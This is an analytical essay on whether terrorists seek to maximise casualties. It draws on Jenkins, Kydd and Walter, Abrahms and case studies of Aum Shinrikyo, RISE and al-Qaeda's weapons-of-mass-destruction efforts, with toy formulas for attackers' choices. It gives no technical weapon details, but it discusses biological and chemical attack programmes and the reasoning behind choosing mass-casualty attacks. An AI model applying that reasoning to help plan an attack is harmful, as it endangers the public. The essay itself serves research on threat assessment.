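Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the best-known answer in 1975, when he asked whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons. He concluded that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", a line that the journalist Judith Miller quotes in *Catastrophe Update*. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he argued that their power comes from the fear they spread, which wins publicity for their cause. Almost anything with the word "nuclear" attached would frighten people, so even a hoax might work. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), Jenkins added that mass casualties could alienate the population, and he counted detonating a nuclear bomb among the least likely threats.

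On this account, deaths are a means of getting attention, and the number needed can change. Jenkins expected it to. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he still thought large-scale killing would not advance a political agenda, but that he predicted more bloodshed as the new century approached. In *The New Age of Terrorism*, he later observed that the worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. The worst toll in a decade can vary widely by chance because tolls have a heavy tail. Still, with the exponent that Clauset and colleagues estimated and the same number of attacks in each decade, one decade's worst toll would be at least ten times the previous decade's only about one time in 25. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although changes in the number of attacks may have contributed.

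Jenkins gave several reasons for it. Long conflicts had made the participants more brutal, and the more squeamish members had dropped out. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political agendas. Terrorism had also become so common that it took more deaths to make the headlines, which gave even a group that only wanted an audience a reason to kill more people. He revised the dictum to say that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". But he wrote that some terrorists still exercised restraint and operated below their capacity.

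Hoffman, Brannan and Ware (2025), in *A Threshold Moment in Terrorist Trends and Targeting?*, go further and say the original dictum appears outdated. They cite Islamic State, which found that videos of its atrocities attracted recruits and donations as well as the world's attention. This is good evidence against Jenkins's assumption that horror drives supporters away. It is weaker evidence that Islamic State gained from high death tolls, because a video of a single execution can reach millions of people, which fits the 1975 dictum rather well.

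Scholars also disagree about whether ideology explains the change. Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist who has studied terrorism since the 1970s, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that they are still arguing about the "New Terrorism" school, which holds that religious motives lead to more indiscriminate and destructive attacks than secular ones.

### Five strategies and the value of a further death

Terrorist organisations usually seek attention as a means to another aim. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter analysed attacks as costly signals, meaning acts that require sacrifices a bluffer would not make. A weak group cannot make people believe a threat just by stating it. It attacks to change what a government, or the public on its own side, believes about its strength and resolve or about whom to trust. Kydd and Walter distinguish five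 strategies and say little about death tolls, but the way each strategy works gives some indication of whether more deaths would help.

*Attrition* comes closest to what a harm maximiser would do. A group using this strategy tries to show that it can keep hurting the enemy until the enemy gives up a policy or territory. According to Kydd and Walter, the more harm the group inflicts, the more likely the enemy is to concede, and they warn that such a group would find the most destructive weapons particularly attractive. In 1983 a suicide attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut killed 241 people, and the United States, which had only a marginal interest in Lebanon, withdrew. After 11 September 2001 it had far more at stake and invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, although it also moved its troops out of Saudi Arabia two years later. More deaths therefore help this strategy only until the enemy would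 rather fight than concede. If a group demands something the enemy cannot give up, it may reach that point with its first large attack.

A group that uses *intimidation* wants a population to obey it, so it kills people who disobey, such as mayors, police officers or, in one Afghan case, the principal of a girls' school. The choice of victims matters more than their number. If the group also kills people who obey, obedience no longer protects anyone and the threat stops working. Death tolls can still be high. In Algeria's civil war in the 1990s, Islamist guerrillas massacred thousands of people they suspected of defecting to the government, often in villages the army was trying to retake. But Kydd and Walter point out that rebels have no such incentive to kill civilians in areas they securely control.

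*Provocation* can fail because an attack is too large. A group using this strategy hopes the government will retaliate so indiscriminately that moderate people turn against it. The Basque separatists of ETA sought this in Spain, and for years the government responded with repressive measures against the Basque community. According to Kydd and Walter, the strategy needs a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". It cannot provoke a government that will not punish innocent people, and a government willing to commit genocide would destroy the population the group claims to represent. The attack therefore has to be shocking enough to bring on repression, but not so shocking that the government destroys that population.

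Groups turn to *spoiling* when a peace agreement threatens their more far-reaching goals, and it may require no deaths. Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had shaken hands with the US national security adviser. Spoiling works if the other side concludes that the moderates cannot or will not control their own extremists, and isolated violence may be enough to convince it. Timing is more important than scale, and Hamas's attacks in the 1990s coincided with the ratification and implementation of peace accords with Israel. Once the talks have collapsed, further deaths do not serve this aim.

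*Outbidding* is the exception among the five, because it rewards escalation. Two or more groups compete to lead the same population, and each uses violence to prove that it will not sell out. Kydd and Walter give three reasons why the public may prefer the more militant group: a hard-line negotiator can extract better terms, fighters are better leaders if the enemy will never compromise, and extreme leaders are less likely to be softened by the income and power of office. Each group tries to appear more committed than its rivals, which can respond in kind. The enemy's reaction hardly matters to this contest, so the prospect of losing concessions does little to restrain the groups. But outbidding raises death tolls only where the public treats enemy deaths as the proof of commitment, because a group can also show resolve in other ways, such as attacking a defended barracks and accepting heavy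 losses.

### Limited and maximalist aims

If strategy determines how groups attack, groups with different goals should attack differently. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, tested this on 69,540 attacks by 600 organisations between 1970 and 2015. They classed preserving the status quo, changing a policy and winning autonomy for a territory as limited aims, and secession, regime change, social revolution and creating an empire as maximalist aims.

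Talibova and Wayne expected groups with limited aims to rely on attrition, because a government may give up something minor to stop the pain. These groups should attack the public often, with simple weapons. No government will agree to its own overthrow, so maximalist groups should prefer provocation and make conspicuous attacks on the state. Their counts partly agree with this:

| Share of each group's attacks | Limited aims | Maximalist aims |
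|---|---|---|
| Against government targets | 62% | 73% |
| With "sensational" weapons (mainly bombs and incendiaries) | 49% | 56% |

The differences are in the predicted direction, and they persisted when Talibova and Wayne controlled for the organisation's size, age and ideology and for conditions in the country attacked. But groups with limited aims attacked government targets more often than civilian ones, which one would not expect from a strategy aimed at the public. They also did not attack more often than the other groups.

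Talibova and Wayne tested two opposite hypotheses about casualties, because attacks on the public might kill more people, but so might bombs. With the same controls, an attack by a maximalist group killed or wounded about 1.2 more people than an attack by a group with limited aims, compared with an average of 6.4 for all attacks. The largest organisations, with tens of thousands of members at their peak, killed or wounded 4.8 more people per attack than those with tens of members, so size made a bigger difference than aims. The whole statistical model explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in casualties between attacks.

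How much a group demands is therefore a poor predictor of how many people its next attack will hurt. The averages also give great weight to a few prolific organisations, because half of the 600 carried out no more than five attacks and the busiest carried out 5,314. Groups with limited aims may still want to kill many people. Talibova and Wayne assume that groups engaged in attrition want as many civilian casualties as possible. If they are right, those groups cause fewer casualties because of the weapons they have, and the data don't rule this out.

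### What an organisation loses by killing too many

An organisation depends on other people for money, recruits and shelter, and it can lose any of these after a massacre. Jenkins wrote in The Washington Times (2007) that terrorists in the 1970s worried that large-scale indiscriminate violence would tarnish their image, alienate the people they claimed to fight for, split their groups and provoke a backlash that threatened their survival.

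Leaders sometimes act on such worries even in very violent movements. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaida's second-in-command, wrote to the head of its Iraqi branch, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in a letter that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence later published. He questioned Zarqawi's attacks on ordinary Shia Muslims and asked him to stop showing the slaughter of hostages, because the movement needed the support of ordinary Muslims, who would find such scenes unacceptable. He suggested shooting the hostages instead. Zarqawi went on attacking Shia civilians. Jenkins describes the same debates among jihadists, about Muslim casualties, whether Shia Muslims might be allies and whether beheadings were counterproductive. Their restraint protects only particular victims, however, and Jenkins judges that jihadists seem ready to murder millions if necessary.

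Sponsors have more to lose than the groups they support, because a state cannot go into hiding. After the United States bombed Libya, Jenkins writes, the Libyan government went on supporting terrorist operations but became more circumspect, and eventually sought better relations with the West. The Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaida, lost power in Afghanistan after the 11 September attacks. Kydd and Walter remark that the Taliban would have been well advised to insist on a delay until they had defeated their Afghan opponents. Sponsors' restraint on terrorist groups weakened after the Cold War, when state sponsorship declined and groups paid for themselves through ransoms, extortion and drugs. Jenkins notes that governments lost influence over terrorist movements as a result.

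Killing civilians may provoke worse retaliation. An article on openDemocracy, based on a study by the political scientist Max Abrahms, argues that people infer attackers' aims from their actions. Al-Qaida said it wanted the United States out of the Persian Gulf, but most Americans concluded from 11 September that it wanted to destroy their way of life, which no concession could satisfy. When a group attacks soldiers and state buildings instead, people are more likely to believe it is protesting a policy. If Abrahms is right, even a group engaged in attrition hurts itself by killing more civilians, and this is his main disagreement with Kydd and Walter. The American withdrawal from Beirut fits both views, because most of the dead there were Marines.

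The prospect of a split restrains leaders who want to keep their squeamish members. But once those members have left, fewer people in the organisation would object to a massacre, so a group that accepts this loss once can be more violent from then on.

These costs fall mainly on the organisation and its leaders, and the person who carries out the attack may not care about them. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, reports that operatives become more inclined to attack the population as they move further from the leadership and gain autonomy. Crenshaw, in CTC Sentinel, thinks that groups that hope to succeed generally want to control violence but give up this control when they call on online followers to attack by any means available. Some leaders accept the costs. Crenshaw observes that those behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023 were willing to kill huge numbers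 of civilians regardless of the consequences.

### Political strategy or comradeship

Everything so far assumes that terrorists choose attacks to advance a political cause. Abrahms doubts this. He lists seven habits of terrorist organisations that a political strategist ought to avoid, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. In outline, terrorist organisations

- do not achieve their stated political goals by attacking civilians;
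- never use terrorism as a last resort, and seldom take the chance to become productive nonviolent parties;
- reflexively reject compromises that offer significant concessions;
- keep changing their political platforms;
- generally attack anonymously, so that the target does not know whom to appease;
- attack rivals with identical platforms more than their declared enemy;
- resist disbanding after consistent failure, or after their grievances have been resolved.

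Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, concludes that terrorists are rational people who use terrorism mainly to develop "strong affective ties" with one another. Their behavior makes sense if we don't assume that they want what their manifestos demand.

Branwen's supporting evidence includes a study of Colombian guerrillas who stayed until their groups demobilised. It found that social and practical needs, shared beliefs and a feeling of importance had kept them there. Financial records of al-Qaida in Iraq indicate that its members gave up at least half of their expected lifetime income, even after counting the group's payments to the families of dead and imprisoned members, so they did not join for the money. Post, in *Prospects For Nuclear Terrorism*, similarly describes an unusually strong motivation to belong as common in terrorists' psychology.

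Replying to Abrahms in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) argue that he overreaches. They say a strategic account can explain all seven habits if it considers what happens inside a group, especially between its leaders and its constituents. Kydd and Walter's strategies already explain some of these habits. A group engaged in spoiling rejects compromise because its goal is to prevent a deal, and outbidding explains why groups with the same platform are enemies. The Shining Path in Peru assassinated members of rival leftist groups for this reason.

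The two sides also count success differently. Abrahms found that none of 28 well-known terrorist campaigns achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Kydd and Walter cite Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Both figures can be correct, since a government may concede something substantial without granting what the group demanded. A group may also sincerely want a goal that it repeatedly fails to achieve.

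The evidence about belonging mostly concerns why individuals join and stay, while the strategic accounts concern what organisations decide. Kydd and Walter themselves write that a volunteer for a suicide attack may want a reward in the afterlife, revenge for a relative or money for his descendants, while the organisation that sends him has a political objective. So members may join and stay for comradeship even when their leaders act strategically.

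Someone who wants comrades has no particular reason to seek more deaths and has a good reason to avoid an attack that would get the group destroyed. But friendship does not reliably restrain violence. Branwen cites research on Palestinian suicide attackers in cells of three to six people, whose trainers cultivated a mutual commitment to die. Loyalty can make a person willing to carry out an attack of any size, and the planner decides how many people it should kill.

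### Fame, revenge and profit

Most of the drawbacks described above do not apply to attackers without an organisation. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* describes the people behind most recent mass violence in the United States as typically unaffiliated citizens. They increasingly come from online communities whose members share resentments and a fascination with violence more than political beliefs. Members have no territory to hold or negotiations to protect, and a massacre may improve an individual's standing in the community even if it would ruin a party's reputation.

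Fame is the personal aim that a high death toll is most likely to serve. Before a man killed nine people at an Oregon college in 2015, a blog post linked to him said that killers seem to get more of the limelight the more people they kill. If coverage ranks attacks by death toll, a person who wants to be remembered has to kill more people than earlier killers did, which gets harder with each new record. But he doesn't have to kill as many people as possible. There are also other routes to notoriety, since the assassin of one president is better known than most people who have murdered dozens.

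Personal revenge usually has particular targets, so it can end after one murder. A man who wants to punish his former employer gains nothing from the deaths of strangers in another city, and he may feel he has failed if he kills 20 people but his old manager escapes. This limit disappears if he blames a whole community or society in general, because then almost anyone will do as a victim, and he can come close to being a harm maximiser.

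For people who want money, killing is mostly a hindrance. Kidnappers can't collect a ransom for a dead hostage, and a massacre attracts the police. In 1935 the New York gangster Dutch Schultz proposed murdering Thomas Dewey, the prosecutor who was pursuing him. According to a mob killer who later turned informer, other crime bosses were willing to kill but refused because they feared that this murder would bring a crackdown on them all. When Schultz seemed determined to go ahead anyway, they had him killed.

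Some analysts think that many terrorist organisations have become businesses of this sort and keep their political goals for show. Kydd and Walter disagree and regard wealth as a means to political ends. On either view, the group has an income to protect. The profit motive does not limit every kind of harm, though. An extortionist may want the largest threat he can make credible, even if he would prefer not to carry it out, and a thief may want to steal as much as possible.

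### Which aims have a stopping point

The first section's attacker with logarithmic values cared less about each further death but still preferred more to fewer. A group that loses support by killing is different. Suppose it gains publicity worth 10·ln(1 + h) from an attack with h deaths and loses one unit of support per death:

v(h) = 10·ln(1 + h) − h.

This value rises until h = 9 and then falls. Above about 36 deaths it is negative, so the group would rather not attack. If both actors could kill 100 people instead of nine, with no more cost or risk, the logarithmic attacker would do it but the group would not. The numbers are invented, but they show why only the logarithmic attacker would become more dangerous if large attacks got easier.

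For attackers who want to provoke a reaction, make a profit or win local support, more destruction helps up to a point and then works against them. For those who want to spoil talks or take revenge on particular people, it stops helping once the talks have failed or the targets are dead. These attackers may not mind further deaths, so only cost and effort restrain them. In a strategy of attrition, more destruction helps until the enemy would rather fight than concede, and a leader who overestimates how much the enemy will bear will go past that point.

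Attackers who want to outbid rivals or become famous have no fixed death toll to aim for, because what they gain depends on what others have done. If a rival group or an earlier killer has caused 20 deaths, an attacker may gain little by killing 15 people but a great deal by killing 21. The next attacker then has to exceed 21. Tolls can therefore climb from one attacker to the next even if none of them wants to kill as many people as possible.

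## Groups and individuals who did want mass death

A few groups have wanted far more deaths than rivalry or fame would require. They come closest to satisfying the aims premise, so if they did not carry out the most destructive attack, the explanation must be cost, means or choice. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, revised until 2001), a survey of the illicit use of biological agents, distinguishes these groups from traditional terrorists, who use violence as a means. It describes mass killing as "the desired end" for such groups, which Carus judges to be uncommon but real.

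### Motives for destroying humanity

The most extreme aim is to kill everyone, or at least to bring down civilisation worldwide. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes three sets of ideas that could lead a group to want this.

They call the first *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so a better one can replace it. It occurs in apocalyptic strains of Christianity and Islam, in new religious movements and in some groups that expect extraterrestrials to save them. Many believers think a chosen few will survive. Most are content to prepare and wait. Only those who think they must start the catastrophe themselves endanger others. Heaven's Gate, one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples, ended in 1997 when its members killed themselves and nobody else.

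*Extreme environmentalism* is the belief that humanity, or its civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front calls humankind an "alien species" in its manifesto. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if he could press a button that would kill millions of people. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, had the narrower aim of ending modern civilisation.

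The last motive is *strong negative utilitarianism*, the moral view that we should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view would approve of a "benevolent world-exploder" who ended all suffering by ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the view.

These motives imply different preferences about death tolls. Linkola comes nearest to a harm maximiser, since he would have welcomed millions of deaths even if billions of people survived. A cathartic utopian who expects to rebuild the world wants the killing to stop before it reaches the chosen few. A negative utilitarian thinks a massacre that leaves most people alive is bad, because it adds pain and grief to the world. In the first section's formula, this person's v is negative for every toll short of nearly everyone and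 then jumps. Such a person would refuse the invented attacks A, B and C, including the one that could kill 100,000 people, and would consider only the tiny chance of killing everybody.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of people want mass death, because there are about eight billion people and some of them suffer from severe depression, delusions or trauma, or hold beliefs that lead logically to Armageddon. The argument is sound, but it depends on a fraction that nobody has measured. If one person in 100 million has this aim, there are about 80 such people. If it is one in 10 billion, there is a 45 per cent chance that there are none. And someone who would cause mass death if it took only the press of a button may not be willing to spend years working towards it.

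Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that a lone individual would find it much harder to cause harm on this scale than several people working together. In most cases, all the members of such a group would have to want that harm. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family obligation, love or a taste for excitement, but few would agree to end the world for those reasons. The remaining motive is ideology, and few ideologies recommend ending the world. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm of this kind in the near to medium term.

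### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other known group to combining apocalyptic aims with the resources to act on them. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues conducted with key members, some of them on death row. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

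Aum had plenty of money and recruited scientists. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that its followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, but he had little practical experience with bacteria.

Aum's choice of weapons was erratic. Members visited an archive in Serbia to look for the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. They were fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Aum also bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The biological programme grew out of Asahara's plan to murder a lawyer who represented members' families,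 when he asked his disciples what the most potent poison was. Potency is a measure of severity, and he did not ask how likely an attack with the poison was to succeed. They killed the lawyer by other means, along with his wife and infant son, but after the election Asahara ordered his followers to obtain the poison they had named.

Between 1990 and 1993 Aum released tonnes of material that it hoped would spread one of two biological agents. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful strain of either agent. Its chemical weapons were more effective. It tried and failed to assassinate individuals with several of them, but the nerve agent sarin killed people on several occasions. On 20 March 1995 its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, and the police then arrested Asahara and other leading members.

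Bleek blames the failure of Aum's biological weapons programme on the cult's bungling as much as on the inherent difficulty of such weapons, and he thinks that if the first obstacle had not stopped the programme, several others probably would have. The police did not hold Aum back. Officers once collected samples after neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

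Aum also avoided the need for agreement among members, a need that Kallenborn and Ackerman find reassuring. A group like this needs one person who wants the apocalypse and several who will not, or dare not, refuse him. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Others worked in the weapons facilities, often probably without knowing what the facilities were for. The inner circle became involved gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. The following year, members killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the group. After that, each participant in a crime had a reason to stay.

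Asahara's choices seem to have been driven more by fixation than by expected harm. Aum seems to have revived its biological programme in 1992 on his whim, not in response to any outside event. Some of the places it attacked also mattered more as symbols than for the number of people who could be killed there, including the Imperial Palace, the parliament building and the headquarters of a rival religious group.

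Persistence after failure is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems. Imagine a harm maximiser with two weapons. One works half the time. The other has never worked, but would kill 2,000 times as many people if it did. By the formula, the second is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above one in 4,000. A simple rule for estimating an unknown probability, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance of success after n failures and no successes at

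1/(n + 2).

After ten failures, the estimated chance of success is still one in 12, so the harm maximiser should try again. Because the difference in severity is so large, he could fail for a very long time without having reason to stop.

But Laplace's rule assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Aum's failures probably had a common cause, and its members had seen signs of it. One of them slipped into a tank of the supposed poison, nearly drowned and did not appear ill afterwards. The cult released the material anyway. A harm maximiser would have learned from this that his estimate of p was far too high and that his advisers were bad at estimating it.

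Aum learned to substitute chemical weapons for biological ones, and Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Yet in 1993, after its second biological agent had failed, the cult went back to the first and failed again. This mix of learning and relapse is hard to reconcile with any stable ranking of attacks. The aims premise may have been true of Asahara, but the means premise was false for his favourite weapons, and the choice premise was at best half true.

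### RISE

RISE had a similar aim but almost none of the resources. Two young men in Chicago, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, founded it in November 1971. Koerner (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, quotes a case study of the six-page manifesto that Schwandner kept in his apartment. According to the manifesto, mankind was destroying itself and the planet, and the environment could be preserved only if everyone died except a select group who would live in harmony with nature. Schwandner planned for eight men and eight women to survive and repopulate the Earth.

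RISE combined extreme environmentalism with a utopian goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that people who intend to repopulate the Earth cannot want an attack that leaves it uninhabitable. RISE therefore did not quite seek to maximise harm, although its plan was still to kill everyone outside the sixteen.

RISE intended to put biological agents into Chicago's water supply, in the hope of killing millions. This plan did not match the group's aim, since even complete success would have left nearly all of humanity alive. Press accounts at the time treated the pair as incompetent fools. The case study that Koerner quotes gives them more credit, since some of the agents they developed had at least the potential to do serious damage. Carus writes that the group was on the verge of using them when the Chicago police arrested the ringleaders in 1972. It is unclear whether an attack would have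 worked. The two men fled to Cuba, where they went to prison. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment.

Carus found that a small group with a biological plot usually had one member with scientific or technical skills, whom the others directed or supported. Such a group can have the skill it needs without being large, but Schwandner needed more people for the world he wanted to build afterwards. Recruiting for such a purpose is dangerous. Suppose each person whom a group approaches either joins with probability s, tells the police with probability r, or walks away and says nothing. The chance that n people join before anyone talks is

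(s/(s + r))^n.

RISE needed 14 recruits besides its founders. Even if people were nine times as likely to join as to report the plan, the chance of reaching sixteen members undetected would be 0.9^14, or 23 per cent. If joining and reporting were equally likely, it would be about one in 16,000. The police did have an informant, who could explain most of the letters in the group's name. Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about agreement applies much better to RISE than to Aum, because Schwandner had no obedient followers and had to persuade strangers.

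There is little evidence that RISE compared attacks by their expected harm. Its manifesto is about who should inherit the planet, and the plan seems to have been the closest thing to an apocalypse that two young men could imagine carrying out in their own city.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to kill on a very large scale but not to end the world. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the US government's efforts to find out whether al-Qaeda had such weapons, thinks he meant it. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), Mowatt-Larssen writes that the leaders gave priority to a nuclear bomb and to biological weapons capable of mass killing. Bin Laden's deputy, Zawahiri, personally ran the anthrax project. The leaders took little interest in crude poisons, which they left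 to local cells.

Sources disagree about how much al-Qaeda spent on weapons of mass destruction. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test found the material genuine. The American Conservative traces the allegation to an admitted embezzler on the run, and argues that bin Laden effectively sabotaged his associates' plans for such weapons by refusing to pay for them. Bergen thinks the group very likely bought radioactive waste. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point puts the budget for the chemical and biological programme in Afghanistan at only $2,000 to $4,000.

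A few thousand dollars is a surprisingly small budget for a top priority, given that Aum spent millions. But Mowatt-Larssen describes a programme that the leaders kept secret from the lower ranks, so the budget may cover only part of it.

The group recruited specialists. Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army captain trained in the United States, set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. Bin Laden also met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who showed him a sketch of a bomb, though Bergen remarks that this is a very long way from building one.

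No al-Qaeda attack with these weapons has caused mass deaths. Harmouch attributes this to the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 and the years of pressure that followed, not to a lack of ambition or even technical ability. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who mainly credits American intelligence agencies. Both have an interest in these explanations, since Morell was praising his own service and Harmouch heads a consultancy that works on counterterrorism for the government. The invasion certainly closed al-Qaeda's laboratory, but it is unclear whether the laboratory would have produced a usable weapon. Aum's difficulties are a reason for doubt, because it had far more money and several years without serious interference.

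Bergen also cites Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and for a time could tax a population larger than New York City's, but produced only fairly crude chemical weapons. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, used chlorine in a series of bombings in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers said the blasts, rather than the chlorine, caused all the deaths.

Another explanation is that the leaders refused to settle for less than they wanted. Mowatt-Larssen argues that they could have carried out small attacks with crude materials, but that few attacks would have seemed a worthy sequel to those of 11 September 2001. His main example is a plot to release cyanide gas in the New York subway in early 2003, which he says Zawahiri cancelled for "something better".

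### The attack that Zawahiri may have cancelled

If that account is right, al-Qaeda's second-in-command turned down a feasible attack because it was too small, as the argument about willing attackers predicts. The journalist Ron Suskind made the story public in 2006 in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, a Time extract from one of his books. According to the extract, an informant told American officials that Zawahiri had learned of the plot in January 2003, when it was 45 days from completion, and had called it off. The informant did not know why. Suskind describes a meeting where Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether American pressure was the reason, or whether Zawahiri had decided that the attack "wasn't enough". American officials were still debating the answer when the extract appeared.

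In ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* (2006), former White House counterterrorism chief Richard Clarke doubted the whole report, saying that intelligence this specific is usually made up and that Zawahiri was too isolated to control a plot inside the United States. He also thought that a team ready to attack would already have done so. Law enforcement sources told ABC News that senior al-Qaeda figures had discussed the plot, but that there was no evidence of a cell in the country ready to carry it out. But Fox News' *Book: Al Qaeda Called Off NYC Subway Plot* reported that, according to a New York police spokesman, the police had known of the planned attack and taken precautions. The FBI would not confirm the details.

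The discussions probably took place, but the plot's readiness and Zawahiri's motive are much less certain. If no team was in place, he gave up very little.

Even if every detail is true, a harm maximiser might not have cancelled. A smaller attack does not normally rule out a later one, and two attacks kill more people than one. Cancelling makes sense only if the smaller attack would make the larger one sufficiently less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the smaller attack would kill 30 people on average and the larger would kill 3,000 if it succeeded. Cancelling the smaller attack would then increase expected deaths only if carrying it out would lower the larger one's chance of success by more than one percentage point. An attack in New York would have brought a huge police response, so a reduction of that size is plausible.

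A leader concerned with prestige would have cancelled the attack for the simpler reason that a modest attack after 11 September would look like decline. Mowatt-Larssen attributes al-Qaeda's desire for a nuclear bomb partly to symbolism. He writes that its leaders were drawn to the image of a mushroom cloud over an American city and did not settle for a more realistic weapon that would only spread radioactive material. Someone who wanted only to maximise harm would have wanted to know how much more likely the easier weapon was to work.

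Some statements by al-Qaeda's leaders suggest that the group also wanted weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Saif al-Adel, now the group's de facto leader, wrote in a book published in 2023 that possessing such weapons was essential but using them would depend on what the enemy did. Harmouch takes such writings as proof that al-Qaeda's intent is undiminished, and cites a statement from June 2025 by a senior figure in its Yemeni branch promising an attack greater than 11 September. But she also says these weapons serve the group mainly as psychological and political tools. Much of their value for that purpose would come from others believing that al-Qaeda had them.

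### How many such actors there are

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion or something else. He argues that if some technology made such destruction easy, even a small residual would make catastrophe extremely likely.

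The size of this group depends on how much time and effort the act takes. Some people would press a button but would not spend a decade on the project, and others might want the end of the world for a week and then recover. If the work took an afternoon rather than years, the group would include anyone with a passing wish for mass death, not only people with stable convictions.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that past terrorism is a poor guide to the future. He expects the knowledge and resources needed to cause a pandemic to keep falling. He worries less about terrorists than about people who sincerely believe the world would be better without humans, whether out of concern for animals and nature or a wish to prevent suffering. He thinks they would probably have no interest in smaller attacks, which would cause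 suffering without advancing their goal. These are the actors whose v jumps only when nearly everyone dies. They would do nothing until they could kill everyone, so they would not appear in any database of past attacks.

Kaufman thinks such beliefs are uncommon but not that rare, and disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom could work in secret for years. He gives no figures for either claim. The known cases don't look much like the people he describes. RISE aimed at one city and Aum at targets in and around Tokyo, although both talked about the fate of the world. Aum's choice would be less strange if, as Kallenborn and Ackerman think, it hoped to set off an apocalyptic war. But Aum was neither careful nor patient, and both groups wanted some people to survive. Nobody has identified a negative utilitarian who tried to end the world.

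If people with these aims wait until success is possible, their absence from the record is what Kaufman's argument predicts, so the record can neither refute the argument nor support it. Trained specialists might offer a better test, because some of them have long been able to do more harm than an ordinary person. Suppose that 10,000 such specialists have worked over the years and that none ever tried to cause a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, if a trait never appears in a sample of n people, up to about 3/n of the population may still have it, at 95 per cent confidence. Here that is three in 10,000, or 2.4 million people in a world of eight billion. Even if specialists resemble everyone else, this record would be compatible with anything from zero to millions of people who would try to cause a catastrophe.

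The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher whom Bergen ranks among the country's leading experts, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If the FBI was right, he is the only specialist known to have killed with a biological weapon in the United States, and his choice to send letters is hard to reconcile with a wish to kill as many people as possible.

An interest in biological weapons also does not prove a wish for mass death. Carus confirmed 27 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists used, sought, threatened to use or showed an interest in biological agents. In one, the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, deliberately made people ill in 1984. They had considered a more dangerous agent but rejected it, mainly because it would have attracted too much attention, and the milder one did what they wanted.

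Much of the danger comes from people who don't want everyone dead. Al-Qaeda did not have to want human extinction to seek weapons that could kill far more people than its past attacks. Organisations with similar aims have been better funded than any known group that wanted to destroy the world, except Aum, and recruits find their aims much easier to agree with.

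## Whether readiness to die removes the cost of a worse attack

Even recruits who agree with a group's aims stand to lose more than their lives by pursuing them. The cost premise treats everything an attacker could lose as a single quantity that is the same for every attack. This is plausible for death and life imprisonment, which nobody can suffer twice, but much less plausible for other losses.

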